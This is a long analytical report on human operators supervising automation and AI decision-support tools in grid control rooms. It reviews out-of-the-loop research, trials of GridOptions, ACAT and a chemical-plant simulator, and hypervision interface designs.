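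**People can't properly check a computer that makes better decisions than they do.** The computer can consider more factors, faster, than the person monitoring it, who can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge asks whose decision should prevail if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. She calls monitoring such a computer "an impossible task".

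That goes too far for power grids, because checking a plan is often much easier than finding one. An operator who could never search thousands of switching combinations can run the proposed one through a simulator. Operators may also have information that the software lacks, and Mussi and colleagues describe a form of railway rescheduling in which they compare the AI's proposals with that information. However, a simulator that uses the same wind forecast as the planning tool will repeat any error in the forecast, so a successful simulation can give false reassurance.

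Bainbridge also reports evidence that automation can make people think harder. In a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots reported more planning with the autopilot on during emergencies involving the aircraft, and the researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think. In abnormal environmental conditions, pilots using the autopilot reported planning in less depth, presumably because it was dealing with the conditions. Automation seems less likely to make people passive when they have another demanding problem to work on.

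Operators do not always become passive willingly. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. This is only an anecdote, but it fits her description of monitoring as very boring and very responsible work that gives people no chance to acquire the skills it requires.

### What experiments have found

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested what happens when automation stops. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system (an early kind of AI that applies stored rules) that left them varying amounts of control. When the system failed and they had to decide alone, lower situation awareness went with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing most likely caused the lower awareness.

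Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined this experiment with 17 others in a meta-analysis. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more of a given stage or extended to a later one. They calculated a rank correlation for each outcome, which is +1 if the outcome rose consistently with the degree of automation, −1 if it fell consistently, and 0 if there was no consistent relationship.

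| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved routine performance and worsened recovery from failure. Its effect on awareness was less consistent, with awareness falling in five experiments, rising in two and showing no relationship in four. The analysis used only rankings, so it can't show how many seconds or errors a given amount of automation adds.

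In the individual figures for Endsley and Kiris, more automation went with much lower awareness and much worse recovery, with a correlation of −0.84 for each. The correlation with self-rated workload was zero, so a workload questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

The most practical finding is about what happens when automation goes from helping people understand a situation to choosing an action for them. In six experiments that compared the two, this change had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people who must be able to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and members of the same team had conducted both. The −0.90 is therefore not a firm estimate, though it is a reason to test the idea in control rooms.

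One experiment in the meta-analysis, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), gives some reason for doubt. In it, 30 people performed a simulated control task during which the automation failed several times. Automating the execution of actions improved normal performance but hurt recovery from failures, while automating the choice among options was associated with lower workload and higher situation awareness. The part of the job that people most need to keep may therefore vary from task to task.

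Automating one task can also affect how people do another. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (Hancock, 2014), twelve professional pilots tracked a target, monitored a display and aimed weapons in a flight simulation. Only the weapons task was ever automated. The pilots responded more slowly on the monitoring task when the weapons task was fully automated than when it was partly automated, even though full automation left them with less to do.

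### How far the experiments apply to control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and only three used experts. Most of the tasks were simple enough to learn in a short training session. Such experiments can show people losing track of a situation within an hour or so, but they can't show how professional skill fades, because students haven't spent years building that skill.

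Experts may know better where to look when automation fails, but they may also have seen it work for years, which gives them more reason to trust it. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but three experiments are too few to be sure.

The experiments that measured recovery also used complete breakdowns, which are hard to miss. In a control room, a planning tool could instead produce a plausible plan from an outdated repair schedule, with no signal for the operator to take over. Performance could then suffer more than in the laboratory, because the operator has to detect the failure before recovering from it.

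Jamieson and Skraaning's more basic objection is that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can predict their behaviour by applying general results from experiments. They would rather build up design principles from research in complex settings. Their objection is a good reason not to use a figure such as −0.34 to forecast how a particular control room will perform. It is a weaker reason to ignore the risk, because the amount of automation also affected the professional pilots in Hancock's simulation.

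### The case for operators as planners

Marot and colleagues argue that grid decisions are becoming too numerous, uncertain and interdependent for anyone to make the best choice in real time. They therefore want operators to become planners, as airline pilots did. Operators would send general instructions, such as voltage targets, to automatic controllers, each managing several substations. Separate protection in each substation would keep equipment within its limits.

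The proposal would address both causes of passivity. Automation would take over logging, reporting and other repetitive work that adds little to operators' awareness. They would spend most of their time diagnosing problems, testing options and weighing risks, which is more engaging than watching a screen.

Planning could reduce total harm even if operators became worse at handling emergencies. Suppose a control room has ten emergencies a year, each causing one unit of damage. If planning prevented nine of them but poorer preparation doubled the damage from the tenth, the annual total would fall from ten units to two. The tenth emergency would have to become ten times as damaging to cancel the benefit. That could happen on a power grid, where a slow response can turn one overloaded line into a regional blackout.

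Operators would still have to step in when the plan fails. Marot and colleagues expect the main events left for people to manage in real time to be very rare faults that automatic equipment can't clear. They also expect new kinds of failure to develop faster and less predictably, so operators' ready-made solutions may no longer work. One reason is that wind and solar plants provide less inertia, the resistance to sudden change that comes from heavy spinning generators. Operators would therefore get less practice at handling failures and have less time to respond to unfamiliar ones.

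Someone who made the plan would still start with an advantage over someone who had only watched. Planning produces the predictions and decisions that Bainbridge thought operators need to keep in mind. The planner knows which lines are close to their limits and which alternatives looked promising. But they know the grid as they expected it to be, and the first job in an emergency is to find out how the real grid differs. If a day-ahead team made the plan, the operator on duty may not have even that knowledge.

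### Does aviation support the comparison?

Airline flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated, although better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed. Heavy automation is therefore compatible with a very good safety record, but its effect on pilots' skills is less reassuring.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

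The skills that declined in pilots were mostly navigation skills. Pilots may have become planners when the autopilot took over steering, but computers then took over much of the navigation too. If AI tools also draft the grid plans, operators could lose the skills that their new role was supposed to develop.

Newer pilots may be more exposed than the airline pilots in that study. Bender et al. (2025) interviewed four flight instructors and seven trainee pilots at a university. The trainees tended to rely on automation but felt ready to fly by hand when necessary. Bender et al. did not test whether the trainees were right, and hand-flying was not the main weakness Casner and colleagues found. In remarks published by the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett said that supervising an autopilot is one thing "when you're familiar with hand-flying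 yourself". She argued that as automation does more of the work, people move further from the core task but still have to recognise when to step in. A grid company can draw on operators with years of manual experience today but may have few left in twenty years.

Operators can have little time to take over from automation. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after the airspeed readings became unreliable, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later. Many accounts describe the crash as an out-of-the-loop failure, but a single accident with several causes cannot show how common such failures are.

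Taking over from automation is also harder on a grid than in an aircraft. When an autopilot fails, the crew can often fly by hand or divert to another airport, but a grid has to keep running. If automation lets a company operate its lines closer to their limits, even the most skilled operators may be unable to run the grid safely by hand. Airline crews also regularly practise emergencies in realistic simulators. Marot and colleagues say existing simulators for grid operators cover only single moments and basic actions, and they want new ones that run whole scenarios over time.

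They would normally have a person confirm any nontrivial decision, except when an emergency leaves no time or an automated process has consistently produced the expected result. The second exception is realistic, because after hundreds of correct results a confirmation may be little more than a click. But it also means that nobody would be reviewing the process when it made its first serious mistake.

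Marot and his co-author Jan Viebahn of TenneT later joined Mussi and colleagues in a 2025 paper arguing that systems should preserve human skills as automation takes over mental work. They favour joint decisions, in which people and AI explore and check options together. They also argue that people will stay motivated only if they have meaningful tasks, some autonomy and timely feedback. These are recommendations rather than trial results.

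## What happened when operators tried AI decision support?

Trials in control rooms and plant simulators have tested AI advice on realistic work problems. Experienced grid operators found one tool very easy to use, and students running a simulated chemical plant acted faster with AI advice than without it. The evidence on situation awareness is weaker and less encouraging. The trials tested one AI tool at a time, so they don't show how operators would cope with many.

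### How GridOptions finds its plans

Each evening, TenneT's operators check whether the flows forecast for the next day would overload any part of the grid. GridOptions suggests plans for relieving that congestion by switching, without redispatch. Each plan sets out how to arrange the substations at every time step of the day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a first version in *GridOptions Tool*. It covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where demand to connect solar parks is high.

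The software estimates the flows for every permitted arrangement, with the grid intact and after each single failure. It keeps arrangements that stay within limits for long stretches of the day and joins them into plans. Minimising the loading on lines may require frequent switching, so the software repeats the search many times with different weights on low loading and infrequent switching. It then groups plans that use the same substations and picks a few from each group, which usually leaves 20 to 30 for the day. The simulator that operators already use then calculates the flows for each remaining plan more exactly.

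Operators compare the plans in a table that shows the highest loading and the amount of switching at each time step. They can open a plan to see the loading on individual lines and the exact switches to change. Relatively simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, enough to bring a line at 105% of its limit back under that limit. In one example, changing two substations in the morning removed the overloads at all but one time step.

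The developers expected a new set of 20 to 30 plans each day to overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. The full search was also too slow. For both reasons, they gave operators a fixed shortlist in the first deployment. The software tests the same plans against each new forecast, and the developers update the list about once a month after reviewing new plans with the operators.

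The shortlist reduces how much operators have to learn each evening, because they only need to judge how familiar plans would perform the next day. But the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list.

### What GridOptions users thought of it

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the tool with all eight of TenneT's senior operators, who were its only users at the time. In individual sessions in the control room, each operator answered the researchers' questions about trust in AI and worked through 11 small tasks. No operator failed a task. Four finished without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

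Only three of the eight operators had a second session, in which they carried out a few broader tasks in their own way and then rated workload and usability. The researchers chose two for their excellent results in the first session, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings, and a third with weaker results to see whether that made a difference.

| Measure | Average score out of 100 | Operators |
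|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI support | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 0 | 3 |

The workload score can't show whether GridOptions saved any work, because nobody did the same tasks without it. A score of zero could come from a very clear display or from an operator who approved plans without much thought. In the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, for example, automation reduced awareness without changing self-rated workload.

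Recordings of the three operators provide some evidence against passive approval. The researchers charted their steps with the Joint Control Framework, a method for describing how people and machines share decisions over time. The operators looked at the usual arrangement of the grid, identified the overloaded hours and lines, then compared alternatives and checked their effects. They followed the order the designers expected, except that they sometimes skipped the substation drawing, which shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew those actions.

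Skipping that check is reasonable when the plans rarely change, but it would be riskier if a monthly update had altered the switching behind a plan that looked familiar.

The operators gave the tool lower ratings, 3 to 4 out of 5, for how "well integrated" it was. In its standard wording, this item is about how well a system's own functions work together, so the ratings don't measure how well the tool fits with other applications in the control room, though they are a reason to look into it.

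The operators' trust score was closer to the middle of the scale. They had little familiarity with AI tools and were neutral about relying on AI, but they were positive about its potential to support their work. They disagreed about how much transparency they needed.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a case in which the AI gave a poor recommendation, and that a more stressful situation might produce different results. The scores therefore don't measure whether an operator would notice a bad plan or could follow the same careful steps during a storm. Viebahn also helped develop GridOptions, which may have made colleagues less willing to criticise it. The study does show that the tool's users can operate it, mostly without help, when they have time to concentrate.

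### An earlier grid tool that its user ignored

Three years earlier, operators responded much less favorably to a prototype called ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool). It used a neural network to recommend remedial actions when the loss of one piece of equipment would push the grid beyond its limits. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues tested it in a realistic control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, as reported in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (2022).

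The trial had a single participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience in real-time control room work. He filled three control-room roles. Over three part-days, he solved six scenarios, each with and without ACAT, and never saw the same scenario twice in one day. A chest sensor recorded the variation in time between his heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental load rises.

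His mental load rose slightly earlier when he had ACAT. He was slightly slower with it on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. He often relied on the operations manual and his own knowledge instead of ACAT's recommendations, so the trial can't show what would have happened if he had followed them.

The operator had practical reasons to distrust ACAT. It identified locations by the numbers used in the grid model, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. Some recommendations also departed from normal operating practice. In five of the six scenarios, he rated ACAT lower than the written procedures on every aspect of trust in the questionnaire.

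The researchers suggest that distrust may have raised his mental load by making him think harder about the recommendations. If so, the extra load came from evaluating the advice instead of passively accepting it. A tool that reduced this load by leading him to accept bad advice would have scored better on workload but done more harm.

Completion time has a similar weakness, because the fastest response to any recommendation is to accept it at once. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), proposes two scores for the quality of a solution. One adds up how far each part of the grid remains outside its operating limits, and the other measures how much equipment the operator switched and how much generation they changed. An operator who quickly accepted a bad plan would do well on completion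 time but badly on at least one of these scores.

One engineer can't represent all grid operators, and ACAT was at an early stage. Its problems still suggest why GridOptions did better. TenneT's developers worked closely with operators, drew the substations in the style of the existing control system, and used plans that operators had reviewed. The trials can't show how much each of those choices helped, because they also differed in many other ways.

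### A simulated chemical plant

Neither grid trial had enough people to compare a group with AI advice to a group without it. Researchers in Italy, Ireland and elsewhere made that comparison using a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole experiment, which had 92 volunteers. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were doctoral students or professors. They had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures.

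The researchers divided them equally among four set-ups, each of which added one form of support:

| Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| All the same colour | On paper | No |
| Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Everyone then dealt with three faults, in the same order:

- **Pressure control fails.** The participant has to set the flow of nitrogen into a methanol tank by hand.
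- **The nitrogen supply fails.** The participant has to switch to a backup, which starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime to keep up the pressure.
- **The cooling system fails.** Only a worker in the plant can repair it, so the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during an alarm flood.

The AI combined two programs. A probabilistic model, built partly from the plant's physical equations, identified the fault and selected the steps to take. A second program, trained by trial and error, calculated the exact setting for a valve or cooler. If that setting fell outside the first model's safe range, the display showed only the range. Participants therefore saw one set of advice and never had to resolve a disagreement between the two programs.

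*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of people with on-screen procedures, one with the AI and one without. It reports 47 participants, but its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48. The data come from the larger experiment, and the two groups match the last two set-ups in the table. One participant is numbered 96, which also suggests that the sample came from a larger pool. Because the samples overlap, agreement between the papers doesn't count as independent confirmation.

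### Did the AI improve awareness?

Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that AI support increased situation awareness, but they warn in their introduction that the support may have reduced it. Their results support the warning more than the claim in the abstract.

| Measure | Result with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Time to first action, last action and recovery | Shorter |
| Accuracy of settings compared with the written procedure | Higher |
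| Number of alarms, and of plant diagrams opened | Lower |
| Severity of the plant's final condition | About the same |
| Workload on NASA-TLX | Lower |
| Awareness on SART | Lower |
| Awareness on SPAM | Lower |

The paper combines the scenarios and converts results to a common scale, so it shows which group scored higher but not how many seconds the AI saved. Members of the team also tested some of the differences for statistical significance and found that the AI group scored significantly lower on SPAM, but SART and overall workload did not differ significantly. In the workload questionnaire, the clearest difference was that people with AI felt less frustrated.

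Those tests could easily have missed a moderate effect. With about 24 people in each group, a standard comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. The AI may have reduced workload by a useful amount, but this experiment doesn't show that it did.

The SPAM scores are the strongest evidence that awareness fell, but the researchers used SPAM in an unusual way. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 instead of timing it, and they asked the two groups different questions. People without AI had to explain which alarm to check first and why an alarm had gone off, while people with AI had to explain what the advice was about and whether it was clear what to do and why. The AI group may have scored lower because they understood the plant less well, or only because their questions were different.

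The eye-tracking results are similarly ambiguous. People with AI looked more at the suggestion box and the controls and less at the procedures. This could mean that they had a narrower view of the plant, or that they already knew the right action and had less need to look elsewhere.

SART doesn't settle the question either, because the difference between the groups was not significant. The formula that Abbas and colleagues print compares the demands of the situation with the attention available, but leaves out the ratings of understanding that belong in the full score. This may be only a printing error.

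The abstract's more positive conclusion may come from comparisons within the AI group. People who acknowledged more of the advice, or found it easier to understand, tended to score higher on SPAM. But the SPAM questions were about the advice, which gave these people an advantage. Even with better questions, this pattern would not show that the AI made people more aware than they would have been without it.

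The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that AI advice made students faster, but no good evidence that it made them more aware. It also doesn't establish whether they lost awareness, or how much.

### The alarm flood

The AI helped least during the alarm flood, when people were busiest. The AI group's accuracy fell and its workload rose. Its members took longer to carry out the advice and opened more of the on-screen procedures to check it. Abbas and colleagues report that it became difficult to recover the plant while following the recommended settings precisely.

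Part of the difficulty came from the advice itself. To keep the reactor stable, the software recommended constant, abrupt increases and decreases in the cooling settings. An automatic controller can make such changes easily, but a person who is also handling alarms cannot, so even correct advice may be too demanding for an operator.

Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software control the process or having people handle it manually when they can't follow the advice closely. Automatic control would relieve the immediate overload, but the operator would then be watching a process that changes too quickly to follow. That could worsen the out-of-the-loop problem if the software later failed.

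The flood was always the last of the three scenarios, so tiredness may also have contributed to the drop in performance. Because it was the hardest scenario, performance would probably have dropped with any form of support.

A much simpler aid, colouring alarms by priority, did seem to help during the flood. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed computer logs from 87 of the participants. Among those using paper procedures, people who had this colouring were less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034) and kept its temperature under control for longer (p = 0.002). The paper calls the second result a slower response, but under its own definition for this scenario, a longer time is better.

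Of the 31 statistical tests in the same comparison, seven were significant at the usual 5% threshold, where one or two would be expected by chance. Prioritised alarms therefore probably had some effect, though the result for the temperature alarm could still be due to chance. In the two scenarios without a flood, the colours made little difference.

Putting the procedures on screen helped less. Participants adjusted the nitrogen flow faster in the simplest scenario (p = 0.029), but not in the others. A control room considering AI advice would benefit from first checking whether better alarms and procedures would solve some of the same problems.

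### When the advice and the procedure seemed to disagree

After each scenario, participants rated how well the alarms and procedures had supported them. For the flood, people with on-screen procedures rated this support 3.32 on average without AI and 3.10 with it. The difference, about 0.15 standard deviations, was not significant. Amazu and colleagues concluded that adding AI did not harm the other forms of support, but with only about 21 people per group, the analysis could have missed some harm.

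Priority colours had a much larger effect on the ratings. During the flood, people with paper procedures rated the help they got in telling alarm priorities apart at 2.19 without the colours and 4.14 with them, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. Much of this difference is unsurprising, because people without the colours had almost no such help to rate.

The researchers observed a problem that the average ratings don't show. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure in full, and others tried to follow the AI and the procedures at once.

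Following both the on-screen procedure and the AI sometimes confused participants. The procedure covered finding the fault, acting on it and checking the result, while the AI gave a shorter list of steps adapted to the plant's current state. A step could appear in one and not the other even when both were right, and participants sometimes saw this as a conflict. Their performance suffered, they trusted the AI less, and those who ran into such conflicts tended to stop using it.

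Several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion, although a button was designed to attract their attention whenever the suggestion changed. Some skipped crucial steps. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none managed to ignore the others.

The paper doesn't report how often each problem occurred, so these observations can't show how common such confusion would be among trained operators. They are still the closest evidence from these trials on how people work with several tools. Two sources of guidance on the same fault confused some people, even though only one source was an AI and both aimed at the same result. In a real control room, two tools may recommend incompatible actions.

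### Trust is different from reliance

The trials measured trust mainly by asking participants about it, but their answers may not match their behavior. Abbas and colleagues describe a participant who used the on-screen procedures instead of the AI, failed the task, and then reported more trust in the AI than a participant who had used it. They suggest that this person believed the AI would have produced a better result. From the questionnaire alone, researchers might have wrongly concluded that this participant relied heavily on the AI.

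The formaldehyde experiment also recorded how closely people followed the recommended settings. That is a better measure of reliance, but the researchers treated those settings as ideal and scored a closer match as better performance. That scoring makes sense when the advice is right, but if a faulty sensor had led the AI to recommend the wrong cooling level, the participant who followed it most closely would have made the worst mistake.

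Testing whether people rely on a tool appropriately requires both good and bad advice. Suppose two operators each receive ten recommendations, of which two are wrong. One accepts all ten, and the other rejects only the two wrong ones. If the trial had included only the eight good recommendations, they would have looked identical. Neither the GridOptions evaluation nor the formaldehyde experiment deliberately included bad advice. ACAT did make recommendations that departed from normal practice, and its user ignored many of them, but with only one participant it is impossible to tell whether this was good judgement or a general dislike of the tool.

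### What one-tool trials leave out

Abbas and colleagues summarise a 2012 study on nuclear plants by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a single software tool to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The tool reduced both errors and decision time by 25%, and the students reported less mental workload. The study did not measure situation awareness.

The table compares what each trial measured. The two analyses of the formaldehyde plant appear together because they come from the same experiment.

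| Trial | Participants | Workload | Awareness | Performance | Reliance | Several AI tools or time horizons together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions (Viebahn and colleagues) | 8 operators; 3 for workload | Yes | No | Yes | Trust ratings only | No |
| ACAT (Wenskovitch and colleagues) | 1 engineer | Yes | No | Yes | Trust ratings and observed use | No |
| Formaldehyde plant (Abbas and colleagues; Amazu and colleagues) | 92, mostly students; 47 in the AI comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trust ratings and match with advice | No; one AI tool alongside procedures |
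| Nuclear procedures (Hsieh and colleagues) | 32 students | Yes | No | Yes | Preference for the tool | No |

A trial with one AI tool can't show how operators handle conflicts between tools. The GridOptions evaluation, for instance, couldn't show what an operator would do if an outage-planning tool recommended taking a line out of service when the chosen congestion plan relied on it.

These trials also can't show whether people would notice the right advice among many other results. Participants knew which tool the researchers wanted to test, and usually had one fault to solve. Some of the students still overlooked the only suggestion box on their screens. With ten tools, an operator would first have to work out which result mattered most.

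Operators may look more careful in trials of a single tool than they would be in a busier control room. The three GridOptions users had time to examine the default plan, the alternatives and the loading on individual lines. Since complacency tends to arise when other tasks compete for attention, the same operators might check less if alarms and three other recommendations arrived halfway through. The workload score of zero covers only a few tasks with GridOptions, not a whole shift with other work.

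The trials also did not test how people handle problems on different time horizons at once. The GridOptions sessions covered the next day's congestion, the ACAT trial covered problems that a possible equipment failure would cause on the grid in its current state, and the formaldehyde experiment covered faults already under way. Nobody had to put aside tomorrow's plan to deal with a failure, then return to find that the forecast had changed. The longest scenarios in the formaldehyde experiment lasted about 18 minutes, too short to show whether people stop checking a tool after months of good advice.

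These tools presented their advice as tables, settings or short lists of steps, which people can compare fairly quickly. None was a language-model assistant. An assistant that answers in free text could help an operator understand why two tools disagree, but its answers could also take longer to read, or give a convincing explanation for a wrong conclusion. The trials provide no evidence on which effect would be stronger.

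One-tool trials are still worth doing because they can identify problems before a tool reaches a busy control room. For example, ACAT used numbers instead of substation names, which was a nuisance with one tool and would be worse with ten. But passing such a trial doesn't show that a tool will help when operators use it alongside others, because a set of tools can slow operators down even if each one saves time when used alone.

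Viebahn and colleagues, who developed GridOptions, warn in their description of it that scattered screens and tools can overload control room operators and reduce their awareness. They want GridOptions to become part of a single hypervision system.

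## How can one interface combine the output of many tools?

A hypervision interface turns the results of many tools into tasks, each covering one problem from the first warning to the completed action. Showing GridOptions, an outage planner and an alarm list on one screen would reduce switching between windows somewhat, but the operator would still have to work out which results belong together. Much of the software for displaying and sharing tasks already exists, and RTE has used some of it for years. Developers have mostly reported designs, workshops and demonstrations, so it is not yet known whether a complete hypervision interface reduces overload.

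### From event to completed task

When a background application detects or forecasts a problem, the interface creates a task, which Marot and colleagues picture as a digital card in a list ordered by priority. In its 2020 paper, the RTE team wanted each task to include the problem, its probable cause, the time left and the possible actions, as well as related events, the people involved, how well each action is expected to work and, eventually, the operator's decision.

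A card can appear hours ahead with only a preliminary diagnosis, which later forecasts refine. The operator can choose one of the suggested actions or propose another. When the chosen action is due, the card can send it to the grid's control systems.

The card records progress, so an operator can pause a task, deal with something more urgent and return without having to remember where they stopped. A colleague can also take over the task, which helps a team share the work.

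Marot and colleagues also wanted to collect logs of past decisions to train AI to recommend actions. But if operators usually accept the first suggestion, the logs will mostly contain the software's own advice, and an AI trained on them will learn little from the operators.

### The decision ladder

The card follows the decision ladder, the engineer Jens Rasmussen's model of the steps people take to handle a problem. The steps for understanding the situation go up the left side, those for weighing options are at the top, and those for acting go down the right side.

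| Part of the ladder | What the operator does | What the card provides |
|---|---|---|
| Left side | Notices the alert, gathers information, diagnoses the problem | Context and a diagnosis |
| Top | Predicts consequences, compares options, chooses a goal | Possible decisions |
| Right side | Defines the task, plans the steps, carries them out | Plans, procedures and a way to execute them |

A novice may need every step of the ladder, but an expert who recognises a familiar overload can go straight from the alert to the switching procedure. The lowest level of the ladder covers such automatic responses, the middle covers following rules and checklists, and the top covers reasoning about problems that no rule fits.

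In Rasmussen's original version, an operator whose action turns out to be wrong has to start again from the bottom. Marot and colleagues added a review step, and their card stores its earlier versions. If the wind forecast changes after an operator has chosen an action, they can go back to the options without repeating the diagnosis. Operators could also hand the task to the software at any step, for example by diagnosing the problem themselves and leaving the switching sequence to an assistant.

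The ladder describes one task at a time and doesn't show which of several tasks should come first. Marot and colleagues want hypervision to prioritize tasks by drawing on every application at once, so that the chosen actions suit the grid as a whole. That is much harder than displaying cards in a list. For example, the switching actions recommended on two cards might each work alone but together overload a third line. Unless a program simulates both actions together, the operator has to discover the conflict.

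Shortcuts are also riskier when they come from the software. An expert who skips the diagnosis relies on years of experience with that part of the grid, but a card with a diagnosis and a recommendation lets a novice skip the same steps without that experience.

### The expected trajectory

Together, the operator's plans define an expected trajectory, the course the grid should follow over the coming hours. Software compares new information with this trajectory. If events depart from it, the operator receives a task to revise the plan, along with suggested solutions.

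Suppose the plan puts a line at 85% of its limit at 2 p.m., and the company accepts anything up to 92%. A noon forecast of 89% creates no task, but a 12:30 forecast of 95% does, even though the line would still be within its limit. The operator therefore learns of the change earlier than with an alarm set at 100%.

The accepted range determines how often the software interrupts the operator. With a limit of 87%, the noon forecast would already have created a task. If the limit had been 99%, the software would not have created one at 12:30, and the operator might have had too little time later.

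Small deviations can also add up. Imagine five identical lines supplying a city, all planned to run at 85% of capacity but now running at 91%. Each is still within its range, so no task appears, yet the lines have lost 40% of their planned spare capacity. Designers can also set a range for the group, but only if they think of that group in advance.

### Three warnings about one overload

In this invented example, three tools produce warnings at 10:00.

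| Tool | Warning |
|---|---|
| Flow forecast | Line 12 will reach 108% of its limit at 14:00 |
| Outage planner | The repair of line 14 is running late; nearby lines may overload from 13:30 |
| Congestion tool | Circuit 4071 will overload; switching at Milton substation would bring it down to 96%, and redispatch to 94% |

When these warnings are separate alarms, they appear in three windows. The operator has to work out that circuit 4071 is another name for line 12 and that the late repair is the probable cause. If each warning takes three minutes to read and linking them takes four, the operator needs 13 minutes to understand the problem.

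To combine the warnings, the software has to match the equipment, the time and the cause. It might produce this task:

| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | Line 12 overloaded from 13:30 or 14:00; the tools differ |
| Probable cause | Line 14 still out for repair |
| Actions | Switching at Milton, to 96%, lead time 10 minutes; redispatch, to 94%, lead time two hours |
| Last time to decide | 13:20 for switching and 11:30 for redispatch, counting from the earlier overload time |
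| Sources | Three tools, all using the same wind forecast |

The operator opens the task at 10:05 but pauses it five minutes later to deal with a transformer fault. By 10:40, a new forecast has lowered the expected loading to 103%, and switching would now bring it down to 91%. The operator simulates the switching, schedules it for 13:00 and lets the redispatch deadline pass. After the switching, measurements confirm that the loading has fallen, and the operator closes the task. The log records who decided, when, and what information they had.

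If the combined task takes five minutes to read, it saves eight minutes compared with the separate alarms. But an operator who doesn't trust it and also reads the three original warnings will spend 14 minutes, one more than with the separate alarms alone.

### What developers have built

OperatorFabric is the part of hypervision closest to everyday use. According to LF Energy (2023), RTE had been using it in production for two years by September 2023. It shows cards from other applications in one list and on a timeline. An early description, OperatorFabric's *A Smart Assistant For System Operators*, compares the list to a to-do list that orders cards by their severity and the period when they are relevant.

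Control centres can also use OperatorFabric to message each other. The sender can require recipients to acknowledge a warning, or set a deadline for answering a question. LF Energy's *TSO-DSO Coordination Using OperatorFabric* (2026) explains that messages go to groups or organisations, so work can continue when one person is unavailable.

The technology outlet TFiR describes OperatorFabric as messaging software at its core. The applications that send the cards must therefore do most of the diagnosis, including detecting that three warnings concern the same line. Some companies have disabled manual card creation, so all their cards come from other applications. This keeps the list consistent, but operators can no longer create their own tasks, as the RTE team wanted them to be able to do.

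OperatorFabric still depends heavily on RTE. *Annual Review for OperatorFabric* (Bouvier, 2025) reports that RTE made more than half of the contributions and held five of the six voting seats on the project's technical committee, with the Dutch regional grid company Alliander holding the other.

InteractiveAI adds an AI assistant. The French research institute IRT SystemX developed it with RTE, the railway company SNCF, the telecoms company Orange and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. The partners first had to agree on a vocabulary, according to a paper that Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues (2026) wrote for a 2024 conference. RTE called an unexpected situation a "constraint", SNCF and Orange called it an "incident", and Dassault called it a "failure". The team settled on "event", which let them design one interface for all four industries.

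Operators and other experts commented on scenarios and mock-ups in a series of workshops, and the designers revised the assistant in response. The assistant offers recommendations when the operator asks, and the operator can always propose a different solution.

The team defined twelve scenarios, including handling several events at once and organising tasks. At the time of the paper, they had worked only on managing a single event. Their next step was to evaluate the final prototype with users.

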